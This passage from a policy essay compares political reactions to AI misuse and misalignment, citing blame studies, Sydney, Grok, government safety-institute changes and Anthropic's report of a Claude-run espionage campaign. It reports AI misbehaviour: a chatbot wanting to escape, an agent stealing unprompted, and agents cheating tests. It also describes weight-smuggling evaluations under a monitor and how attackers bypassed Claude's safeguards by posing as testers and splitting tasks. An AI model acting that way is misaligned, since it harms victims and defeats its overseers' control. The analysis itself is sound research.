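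Danaher considers a remedy borrowed from the military, in which senior managers of a company that releases autonomous machines would accept responsibility for them in advance, as a commander does for troops. Punishing the managers would be less unfair because they would have known the terms. But he doubts that it would always feel just. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his troops' crimes, although his communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of what they had done. Many people still think the verdict was wrong. A strict rule might also discourage companies from making useful machines, such as cars that crash less often than human drivers, and it would be hard to apply to software written by scattered volunteers.

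Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is a responsibility gap, because he thinks too many people are responsible. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as bad luck, and the parents have a right to demand an explanation. Kiener thinks people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they met that obligation. When a self-driving lorry kills someone, those people could include the engineers who wrote its software, the team that tested it, the officials who checked it against the rules and the person using it.

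Kiener's account fits how legislatures behave, since a committee can question a chief executive without first proving that she did anything wrong. But the lorry driver in Kiener's example can meet his obligation by saying that he did his best and failed. A public that wants punishment is unlikely to accept that answer from a technology company, so Danaher's gap remains for anyone who wants more than an explanation.

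Danaher expects people to fill the gap somehow. They may blame a scapegoat, such as a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution, lose faith in courts that have nobody to convict, or take the law into their own hands. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Later that year, apparently in retaliation, people in a nearby city threw rocks at self-driving vans belonging to a different company, Waymo, and slashed their tyres.

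Danaher's theory therefore predicts that people would be angry about a misalignment incident but would have no one who deserves the blame. That anger could produce a harsh political response to whichever company is most closely connected to the incident. Misuse would be the stronger warning sign only if people were less angry about misalignment than about misuse in the first place.

### Less outrage at an algorithm

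In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) tested this in eight studies with almost 4,000 participants. In the basic version, participants read about an invented technology company, AeonTech, that received many applications from women but hired almost none. Each application got one to five stars, and only those with the most stars reached the hiring committee. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had systematically given women fewer stars, and the others read that a self-learning algorithm had.

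Participants were less outraged when the algorithm discriminated than when the human did. Their average outrage was 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the human, on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread). Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Bigman and colleagues named the effect the algorithmic outrage deficit. Five further versions of the study, including some about race and age, found differences between 0.26 and 0.80 standard deviations.

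The smallest of these differences came from the sample that best resembled a national population, about 1,500 people in Britain. In the main American test, the first 240 participants showed no reliable difference. Bigman and colleagues then registered a plan to recruit more people, and found a difference after doing so. The difference is probably real, but politicians should expect it to be about as small as it was in the British sample.

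Perceived motive seems to explain most of why participants were less outraged by the algorithm. They thought the human specialist was prejudiced against women, but were less willing to think this of the algorithm. Once Bigman and colleagues controlled for this, whether a human or an algorithm had done the rating made no further difference to outrage. They distinguished motive (why somebody acts) from intention (whether somebody means to bring about the result). Both contributed to the difference in outrage, but motive accounted for more than twice as much of it as intention did.

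The researchers then tested whether motive was the cause by varying what participants knew about the programmers. Participants imagined that Amazon had used an algorithm that discriminated. Some read that it came from a software company known for hostility to women, where men held 95% of the programming jobs and earned more than women. Others read that it came from a company founded by women, with equal numbers of men and women and equal pay. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 5.85 when the discriminator was human, 5.83 when the sexist company had written the algorithm, 5.52 when the algorithm's origin was unknown, and 4.96 when the egalitarian company had written it.

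Knowing about the programmers' sexism removed the deficit. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may simply have been angry with the sexist company. Politically, the result would be much the same. When people are less angry about an incident because there is no human criminal, a leaked memo about the developer's carelessness could restore their anger. If the finding carries over from sexism to safety, a developer known for caution would also face less anger than a careless rival over an identical incident.

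The table shows how harshly participants in Bigman and colleagues' research judged the company that used the algorithm, on a scale from 0 to 100 (harshest).

| Judgement of the company | Human screener | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage before participants learned of any discrimination | 11 | 24 |
| Outrage after they learned of it | 60 | 65 (no reliable difference) |
| Negative view, when participants compared two companies side by side | 60 | 54 |
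| Liability for intentional discrimination | 67 | 49 |

The first two rows come from the same people, who rated the company twice. Many disliked the use of an algorithm to screen job applicants even before they heard of any discrimination. News of the discrimination raised outrage at the company by 41 points, compared with 49 for the company with a human screener. The rise was smaller, as the theory predicts, but the company with the algorithm still faced at least as much outrage in the end. An AI developer might be in the same position, because many people already distrust its product.

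The liability question favoured the answer that a machine shields its owner, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants, all men, read that the lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice. Anyone who doubts that an algorithm can be prejudiced should find the company less liable on that test, but might still find it negligent. If the result depends on the legal test, it may disappear when a legislature changes the test.

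People can also be less outraged without demanding less. Technology workers in Norway were again less outraged by the algorithm, especially those who said they knew more about AI. Yet Bigman and colleagues found no reliable difference in how strongly these workers wanted a public apology, an internal audit or an effort to hire more women. The analysis included only 155 people, so it could have missed a modest difference.

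### Findings in the other direction

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported the opposite judgement of motive. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who took the same discriminatory action. Yochanan Bigman had also led the earlier research. If perceived motive drives outrage, these participants should feel more outrage at the algorithm. News reports about biased software may have caused the reversal by teaching people to expect bias, but nobody has established this.

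The deficit did not protect public bodies in the Netherlands either. In a survey experiment with 2,483 people there, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, 2025) found that participants held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. The Dutch had particular reason to be alert, because their government had resigned in 2021 after tax officials, who relied partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

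But participants held the organisation more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside supplier had. Most organisations that use AI agents get them from a developer, as the haulage firm did, so they may escape some of the blame. It matters a good deal whether that blame shifts to the developer, or whether developer and customer can blame each other until people lose interest.

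Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found that people can blame several parties at once. In three studies with 1,153 participants, they asked separately how much blame should go to an AI system that made a harmful decision, the people who designed it and the people who used it. Participants put a lot of blame on both designers and users. An unfair decision mainly increased the blame for designers, and a more harmful one mainly increased the blame for users. Neither unfairness nor harm had much effect on blame for the machine, which depended on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Those who did blamed it as much as they blamed the humans.

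Lima and colleagues also tested whether people assign blame differently when an AI system explains its decision. A simple explanation made no difference. When the explanation revealed that the system had based its decision on race or gender, participants blamed the designers and users more, but not the machine.

### When a driver shares control with a car

When a human driver and an automated system share control of a car, people can blame either or both for a crash. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which such a car kills a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public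 may underreact to faults in automated cars.

Lima and colleagues report that Liu and Du found the opposite, that people overreact to crashes caused by automated vehicles. The two results are compatible if people's reactions depend on whether a human had a chance to prevent the crash. A driver who should have been watching the road is easy to blame. When the car alone causes the crash, people have only the machine and its makers to blame, and they may judge these by a stricter standard than they apply to one another.

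The Tempe crash followed the pattern that Awad and colleagues described. The automated system failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian in time, and the safety driver was not watching the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminally charging Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Companies that use AI agents often ask an employee to approve what the agent does. If the agent then breaks into somebody's systems, that employee may likewise be blamed, even if he had 200 actions to approve that day.

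### Why the results differ

The type of harm probably explains part of the disagreement. Discrimination is wrong partly because of the attitude behind it, so it looks less wrong when it comes from an algorithm that seems to have no attitude. The harm to a pedestrian killed by a car doesn't depend on attitude. The outrage deficit should therefore be larger for insults, bias and betrayal than for deaths and financial losses. A break-in by an AI agent lies somewhere between these groups. A burglary is frightening partly because somebody chose the victim, but the victim also has to repair the damage.

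How independent a machine seems also affects whom people blame. Danaher describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people assigned more responsibility to a delivery robot when it acted more independently, and less when it explained what it was doing. People may also see a more independent machine as less connected to its makers. Lima and colleagues tried to test the effect of autonomy by varying how independent their AI system appeared, but participants' impressions changed too little to do so.

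What Stone called the causal story affects anger as well as blame, because it can change the motive people perceive even when the action and the machine stay the same, as in the case of the sexist programmers. The haulage firm's agent had a motive of a kind, since it took the money to finish paying invoices on time. It is harder to hate anyone for that than for a criminal's greed. But a reporter who describes the same agent as putting its orders above the law makes its motive sound more sinister without changing any of the facts.

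### When the machine becomes the culprit

Sparrow assumed that people would find it hard to hold a machine morally responsible. Kneer and Christen turned his example into an experiment with 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the scenario, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. Some participants read about an experienced human pilot, others about an AI pilot able to make its own decisions. They rated how responsible the pilot and the general were. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI pilot morally responsible, and they partly excused the general who worked with it.

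This closes part of the retribution gap, but badly, because the blame goes to something that cannot suffer from it. A military court can do nothing useful to an AI pilot, and blaming the pilot benefits the general who sent it. Danaher had warned that manufacturers might exploit this tendency. He cites an experiment in which people held robots more responsible the more human they looked, so a company that feared blame would have a reason to make its robots look more human. Developers mostly have other reasons for giving an AI assistant a name and a personality, but doing so could also protect them from blame. In 2023, reporters wrote about Microsoft's search chatbot as a moody character called Sydney, and many readers heard more about Sydney than about Microsoft's testing.

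Treating the machine as a person does not necessarily make people angrier. In another study, Bigman and colleagues described an algorithm that discriminated to some participants as humanlike, with its own tastes and opinions, and to others as a tool that performs calculations. Participants rated the humanlike version as more prejudiced, at 60 out of 100 compared with 46 for the tool, yet outrage was 52 in both groups. In the statistical analysis, two effects appeared to cancel each other out: seeing more prejudice in the humanlike algorithm increased people's outrage, but they were more lenient towards it than towards the tool at the same level of perceived prejudice. Bigman and colleagues suggest that being humanlike leads people to trust and forgive a machine.

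Neither experiment asked participants to judge a manufacturer, so the evidence that a machine with a personality protects its developer from blame is indirect. The protection may also depend on who else people can blame. In the 2026 experiments on how people attribute causality in cases of AI misuse and misalignment, participants preferred to blame a human over an AI that had taken the same action. Kneer and Christen's general was more distant and had ordered a different attack. An AI developer is more like the general, since it is usually far away when its system does harm.

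### When misuse turns people against AI

Learning how people misuse AI can increase support for restricting the technology itself, even when there is a human culprit to blame. In a June 2024 experiment with 1,985 Americans, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) told some participants how campaigns use AI to deceive voters, for example with fake recordings of candidates, and told a control group nothing. They then asked whether governments should immediately halt and forbid the development and use of powerful AI for the time being. Of those who had read about deception, 38% agreed, compared with 29% of the control group.

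With about 500 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from 3 to 15 points. Even 3 points would be a notable effect for a short text, because the proposal went far beyond elections. Participants who had read about deception also wanted stricter rules for AI in campaigns and felt they had less control over their own lives.

In a further experiment, Jungherr and colleagues tested whether people like a party less when its candidates use AI deceptively. They recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, and told some of them that candidates from one party or the other had done so. Participants disapproved, and partisans saw the deception as a violation of campaign norms even when their own side was responsible. But participants did not like the offending party any less. Among Democrats, support for halting AI rose whichever party was responsible. Republicans were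 more favourable to a halt to begin with, at 39% against 28% of Democrats.

Misuse can therefore make people wary of AI itself, even when the culprits escape blame. This is encouraging for those who want limits on developers and fear that people will direct all their anger at a human culprit. But a political party is an unusual culprit, because its supporters have strong reasons to forgive it and may find it easier to condemn the tool. A ransomware gang has no loyal voters, so people who learn of its crimes can be angry with the gang and not with the AI company. The experiment also cannot show that deliberate deception has a greater effect than misalignment, because participants did not read about an AI system that deceived voters without anyone asking it to.

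### An experiment that would compare the two

Bigman and colleagues compared machines with humans, and Jungherr and colleagues compared ways in which humans use machines. Neither group compared misuse with a misalignment incident of equal harm and then asked what the government should do. The 2026 experiments on causality come closer, but a preference for blaming the human over the AI doesn't show which policy people would prefer.

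A suitable experiment could use the $2 million theft from the payments company. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one version of the theft and keep the sum, the leaked password, the AI agent and the developer the same wherever they appear.

| Version of the theft | What a comparison would show |
|---|---|
| A criminal tells the agent to rob the company | The misuse version, for comparison with the others |
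| The haulage firm's agent takes the money unprompted | Whether the response weakens when nobody intended the harm |
| The same, but the developer had ignored warnings about its agents | Whether a developer's knowledge can take the place of malice |
| A criminal uses the agent, and police cannot find out who it was | Whether people need a known culprit or only a malicious one |
| A criminal does it without AI | How much of the response concerns AI at all |

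Participants would rate their anger and how much they blamed the developer, the agent, and either the criminal or the haulage firm. They would then judge specific policies, such as more money for police, mandatory safety tests, fines for developers and a halt to development. Misuse might raise support for policing while misalignment raises support for testing, and a single question about whether the government should "do more" would not show that difference. Each policy should come with a cost, because it is easy to approve of a free one. Researchers could also offer participants the chance to sign a real petition, which is a little closer to politics than a rating is.

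The experiment would have to be fairly large. For a 1 in 20 risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, researchers need about 15.7/d² people in each version, where d is the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an outrage deficit of 0.26, as in the British sample, would take about 230 people per version. Detecting differences in policy opinions would take more: about 430 people per version for a nine-point difference, such as 29% versus 38%, and about 1,400 for a five-point difference. A smaller study that found no difference would not show that culprits are irrelevant.

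Researchers could also vary the wording of the misalignment version, describing it to some participants as a software fault, to others as a rogue AI, and to others as a company's product robbing another company. If the wording changed support for regulation more than the presence of a criminal did, then how officials and reporters first describe an incident would matter more than whether anyone intended it.

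## 2023 to mid-2025: misbehaving chatbots and the turn to AI security

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Within days, people were arguing about whether the chatbot was faulty or had a personality, but few were looking for a culprit. This episode fits the idea that the public sees misalignment as either a bug or a personality better than any other does.

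### Sydney

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, spent two hours typing to the chatbot, and its replies grew stranger. It said that its name was Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name, and that it wanted to escape the search engine. It also said it loved Roose and, as Fortune (2023) reported, insisted that he was "not happily married". In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) took back the praise he had given Bing a week earlier. He had thought that factual errors were the main problem with such systems, but now he worried that the systems would learn to influence people, and sometimes persuade them to do harm.

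Microsoft treated the replies as a fault. The company explained in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, that sessions of 15 or more questions could produce answers outside "our designed tone". Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it tended to copy the user's tone. Microsoft then limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*. Soon afterwards the chatbot began ending conversations in which users mentioned feelings or the name Sydney, as Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings*.

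Microsoft could have known earlier that its chatbot misbehaved. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, drew attention to a complaint posted on the company's support forum on November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A user in India had described a Bing chat mode that argued with him and rejected his feedback. On Deborah Stone's theory, campaigners need a record like this to turn an accident into a story of carelessness. But nobody had lost money or been hurt, so there was little reason to tell that story.

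Many users instead saw Sydney as a character. According to the newsletter *AI Roundup 003*, they accused Microsoft of "lobotomizing" Sydney and adopted the slogan #FreeSydney. More than 1,600 people signed a petition to preserve the old version. These users did see Microsoft as a culprit, but for silencing the chatbot rather than releasing it, and they wanted fewer restrictions. Their affection fits Bigman and colleagues' finding about leniency towards humanlike algorithms, though Sydney's fans were a self-selected group and most of the public never used the chatbot.

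Officials did little or nothing. No regulator appears to have opened an inquiry into Sydney, so the response barely reached the level of attention.

### A warning shot is a conclusion

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern uses Sydney to argue that people who are waiting for a warning before they worry about AI will never accept that they have received one. Observers who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether an event was a warning shot or an "easily patched minor bug of no importance".

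The first is that a warning shot, by definition, does no harm. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire at a car and kill the people inside, nobody calls it a warning shot. People who say they will worry after a warning shot are therefore asking for a harmless event to convince them of a danger, and a sceptic can always reply that the event was harmless.

Gwern then argues that early failures will be funny, because a system too weak to do damage will also be clumsy at deceiving or threatening anyone. A small child's threat to kill a parent is funny in the same way, and adults can laugh at it because nearly all children grow up to be decent people. Nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about AI systems, but people find their clumsy attempts funny anyway.

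The last part is habit. Before most industrial disasters, workers learn to live with faults that cause no immediate harm, and companies have an incentive to do the same. By 2024, according to Gwern, Sydney-like personas had turned up in other companies' models, probably because the models had learned from web pages about Sydney. The most striking examples came from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had not yet been trained to act as a polite assistant. This suggests that Microsoft's restrictions had not fixed the underlying problem, but by then people treated the persona as an old joke, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY" that August.

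Gwern is right that Sydney settled nothing, but goes too far in concluding that there will be no warning shots. Officials took Three Mile Island as a warning although nobody had died, and the melted core showed how serious the accident had been. No such physical evidence could show how close Sydney had come to hurting someone, and it had probably not come close at all.

Gwern's argument also barely mentions culprits. It would apply just as well to a bungled crime, yet people do not always laugh at those. In December 2001 Richard Reid tried and failed to light a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami. Passengers and crew overpowered him, and American airports later made travellers take off their shoes for years. The presence of a culprit may have made this harmless failure frightening, since anybody could imagine a more competent man with the same intention. The timing may also explain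 the fear. Reid acted three months after the September 11 attacks, when Americans had already seen a successful attack, whereas nobody in 2023 had seen an AI system carry out a threat.

### Grok in July 2025

Two years later, officials on three continents reacted to misbehavior by Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X. On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend the company instructed it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On July 8 Grok posted praise for Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", and gave advice on breaking into a particular user's home. Within an hour it repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times. xAI switched off its replies that evening.

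Twenty members of the US House of Representatives, all but one of them Democrats, wrote directly to Musk about the "internal actions that led to this dark turn". Their letter, published in full by Congressman Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), includes posts in which Grok attributed its new behaviour to "Elon's recent tweaks", and the members asked Musk what those changes had been. They were using the chatbot's output as evidence against its maker. This evidence was weak, since a chatbot has little reliable information about why it produces what it does, though the posts did point investigators to the right company.

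Fourteen senators and two House members sent a second letter, which Senator Hickenlooper's office published as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They called the company's failure to prevent the posts "reckless, unacceptable, and antisemitic". They noted that xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" in May, when Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. They also asked, somewhat sarcastically, whether xAI planned any version of Grok in which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug".

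In August xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told the House members in reply that the posts were "a bug, plain and simple", according to the news outlet Jewish Insider. By then there were four different accounts of who or what was to blame for the episode.

| Account | Cause of the posts | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 9 | Grok was too eager to please users and too easy to manipulate | Partly the users who provoked it |
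| xAI, August | An update switched on old instructions by mistake | Nobody in particular |
| House members | Changes that Musk had announced, and perhaps the training data | Musk and xAI |
| Second letter | Too little testing before release | xAI, for recklessness |

This is the contest over causal stories that Stone described, and it began within days. It also counts against the idea that people read such an event as a bug or a character. The nickname "MechaHitler" did spread as a joke, and xAI insisted that the cause was a bug, but the lawmakers described wrongdoing by a company from the start. This was easy to do because Musk was famous, had many opponents, and had personally announced the improvement. A less well-known developer might have kept the discussion on the software.

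Having a culprit did not lead to a strong response in the United States. xAI was free to ignore the questions in the letters. Representative Tom Suozzi, who had led the House letter, said he was "encouraged" by the thoroughness of xAI's reply, though he warned the industry about bias. Days after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million to use a version of Grok. Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025) described one group's objection. In September, Senator Warren's office published *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), which included her question about who would be accountable if Grok failed at the Defense Department. A group of senators was still objecting after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, which gave them a second reason.

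Turkey went further. A court blocked some of Grok's content, and prosecutors opened an investigation, because the chatbot had produced insults to President Erdogan, the country's founder, Atatürk, and religious values. According to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), the authorities relied on about 50 posts and on laws that allow up to four years in prison. Those laws were written for human speakers. Prosecutors had no human speaker in this case, but the authorities could still block the content. Daily Sabah reported that Poland's digital affairs minister planned to complain to the European Commission about Grok's remarks on Polish politicians, including the prime minister.

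Turkey, the country that took enforcement action, already prosecuted people for such insults. Its officials had a broader law than American officials did, and a government that often uses that law against its critics, but they had no clearer culprit.

### Whether developers find the cause

A company that calls an incident a bug should be able to say what the bug was. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called for a halt to frontier AI development in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that AI developers can. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, contrasts AI with spaceflight. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced it to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant pipe. They also worked out why the fire had spread so fast and why the crew could not open the hatch. NASA could then redesign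 the spacecraft, and six of the seven missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI system does something nobody asked for, the developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare. The developer does not find out what went wrong inside the model, because developers grow models by training them rather than designing their parts. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which was still present in August 2025 after months of attempts to remove it.

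xAI's explanation of the Grok posts is a fair test of this argument, since the company published unusual detail. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduced the statement. An update late on July 7 had restored old instructions to the text that Grok received before each post, and it stayed live for 16 hours. To find the harmful lines, xAI's engineers ran ablations, which means that they removed parts of the instructions and watched how the output changed. They identified three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to match the tone and context of a post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together these led Grok to echo whatever extremism was already in a thread. xAI deleted the old code and published the new instructions.

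This contradicts part of what Yudkowsky and Soares say. The engineers ran experiments, found a specific trigger, and did not retrain anything. Lim told the House members that the update had not changed the model's parameters or training data.

But xAI's account stops at the instructions. It doesn't explain why Grok responded to those three lines by praising Hitler, when plenty of people could take them as advice about writing and never do so. The House members had put almost this question to Musk when they asked why a reasonable observer should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns in the model itself. Lim answered that the model had "remained unaffected throughout". She meant to reassure them, but her answer also implies that whatever made the model respond to blunt instructions with Nazi slogans was still there after the repair. Microsoft had already identified a similar trigger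 in 2023, when it warned that its chatbot copied the user's tone.

The objection is therefore too strong about triggers but mostly right about models. Sycophancy was a similar case. After OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to ChatGPT in April 2025, it identified several training changes that had probably contributed, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings. That is more than retraining the model and hoping the problem goes away, but it is much less thorough than an air-crash report, and no outside investigator checked either company's account.

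Attributing the problem to three lines of text also limits the political response, because lawmakers have nothing left to ask for once the company deletes those lines. If the cause had been how developers train models, xAI's competitors would have had to answer for it too.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a disaster with a human culprit. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might say that the danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this may be too cynical.

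### From safety to security

By mid-2025 the British and American governments had both reorganised their AI testing bodies around people who might do harm with AI. On February 14, 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, described the institute's focus as serious risks with security implications, such as people using AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle promised protection from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions".

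The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes one of the team's methods. Researchers wrote a large set of requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing. They gave the requests to various models and had another model grade each answer as substantial help, unsubstantial help or a refusal. Developers could then see where their models gave too much help.

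Kyle said that the UK AI Security Institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. The research agenda supports him. It includes a team for autonomous systems, which had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, while it completes a legitimate job and an AI monitor watches. The team also planned to measure how inclined models are to preserve themselves and get around controls. In *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the institute described a separate group that worked on preventing serious harm from systems that are "not under human control".

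Ministers knew about this work but did not publicise it. Kyle (2025) wrote at the end of a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them. The press release ten days earlier had not mentioned risks from the models themselves, and all its examples were of misuse.

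The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Misalignment was still known mainly from staged tests, so it could hardly count as "demonstrable". CAISI's remit did include "covert, malicious behavior" by AI systems, but only in connection with adversaries' systems and the foreign influence they might carry, so it treated a model's secret misbehavior as the result of an enemy's tampering.

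CAISI nevertheless did some work on models that misbehave without an attacker. In December 2025 its researchers published an account of how AI agents cheat on tests, which is listed on the *CAISI Research Blog* of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI later asked the public for information about the security risks of agents, including agents that pursue the wrong objective without being attacked. MeriTalk described that request as part of a wider move at NIST from evaluating existential risk towards security practice. At least in public, American work on loss of control was more limited than British work.

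In 2026 the body changed its name again, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Its remit, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still gives the same three examples of demonstrable risk.

These changes support the first step of the claim, that a human attacker fits existing institutions. The criminal misuse team had a ministry to work with on its first day, while the alignment researchers had no such partner. The changes are weaker evidence about anger, because neither government was reacting to an outrage. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations". Both governments wanted to look friendly to AI companies, and "security" was a word ministers could use with both generals and investors.

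### A missing culprit or too little harm?

Sydney did no measurable damage and had no obvious culprit, so either could explain the silence that followed. Grok helps a little to distinguish these explanations, because it had a culprit whom lawmakers named within days, and the American response still went no further than letters. Small harm explains that better than a missing culprit does, although Musk's influence and American protections for speech may also have restrained officials.

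A small case of misuse from the same period suggests the opposite. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, said he had wanted to warn people about AI. Biden won easily, so the calls probably did little damage. Within three weeks the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls covered AI voices, and it later fined Kramer $6 million. A jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

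The case led to enforcement and a binding ruling, though the harm was arguably no greater than Grok's. Having a human culprit helped, since officials had somebody to fine. But they also had a law about phone calls that was more than 30 years old, and politicians are unusually attentive when elections are involved. No comparable American law covered a chatbot that praised Hitler. Misuse may have drawn a stronger response here more because existing law already covered what the culprit had done than because people were angrier with him.

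Unintended harm drew a much stronger response once people had died. Several families sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers who had had long, intimate conversations with the companies' chatbots. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to hand over information about their companion chatbots. A month later California passed a law that requires operators of such chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The companies had not intended the deaths. The parents accused them of carelessness, and legislators acted without waiting for a court to decide whether the parents were right.

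## November 2025 to July 2026: crimes committed with AI

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage. If having a human culprit strengthens the political response, a foreign government using AI to break into companies should provoke a strong one, because it does so deliberately. By contrast, the parents who blamed chatbot companies for their children's suicides had to persuade legislators that carelessness was enough to hold the companies responsible.

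### A foreign state as the culprit

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September and named the group GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It did not name the victims, estimate the cost of the damage or explain how it traced the group to the Chinese state.

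The operation resembled the invented robbery of the payments company. Human operators chose the targets and gave most of the work to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. The operators also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. They had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

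Both kinds of attribution were therefore unusually easy. Anthropic blamed a foreign state and had records of what its own model had done. It banned the accounts, warned the victims, informed the authorities and improved its detection systems.

Thirteen days after the announcement, three leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. They seemed to treat the company as a helpful witness, citing its "central role" in detecting and disrupting the operation. They also wrote that the case showed what a capable state could do even when AI companies maintained strong safeguards, which assumed that Anthropic's safeguards were strong although nobody outside the company had yet examined them.

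Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified on December 17. The official transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows that the hearing also covered quantum computers and cloud services. Andy Ogles, who chaired it, said at the start, "This is not about slowing innovation." Much of the discussion concerned China, better defences and faster information sharing between companies and government.

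Some members made the attack sound more dramatic than it had been. Josh Brecheen said that such attacks now needed "little to no human interaction", although Anthropic had reported that humans gave approval at each important stage. Seth Magaziner called it China's first AI-powered attack "against our country", although Anthropic had reported targets in several countries. One would expect these descriptions to have increased the pressure for action, since they exaggerated AI's independence and presented the United States as the victim.

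Magaziner asked what regulation would guarantee adequate safeguards in commercial AI products. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, answered by describing a voluntary security framework, and Magaziner's time ran out. LaMonica McIver asked about the risks of leaving AI unregulated. Another witness, the investor Michael Coates, wanted clear rules but warned that differing state laws might hold companies back.

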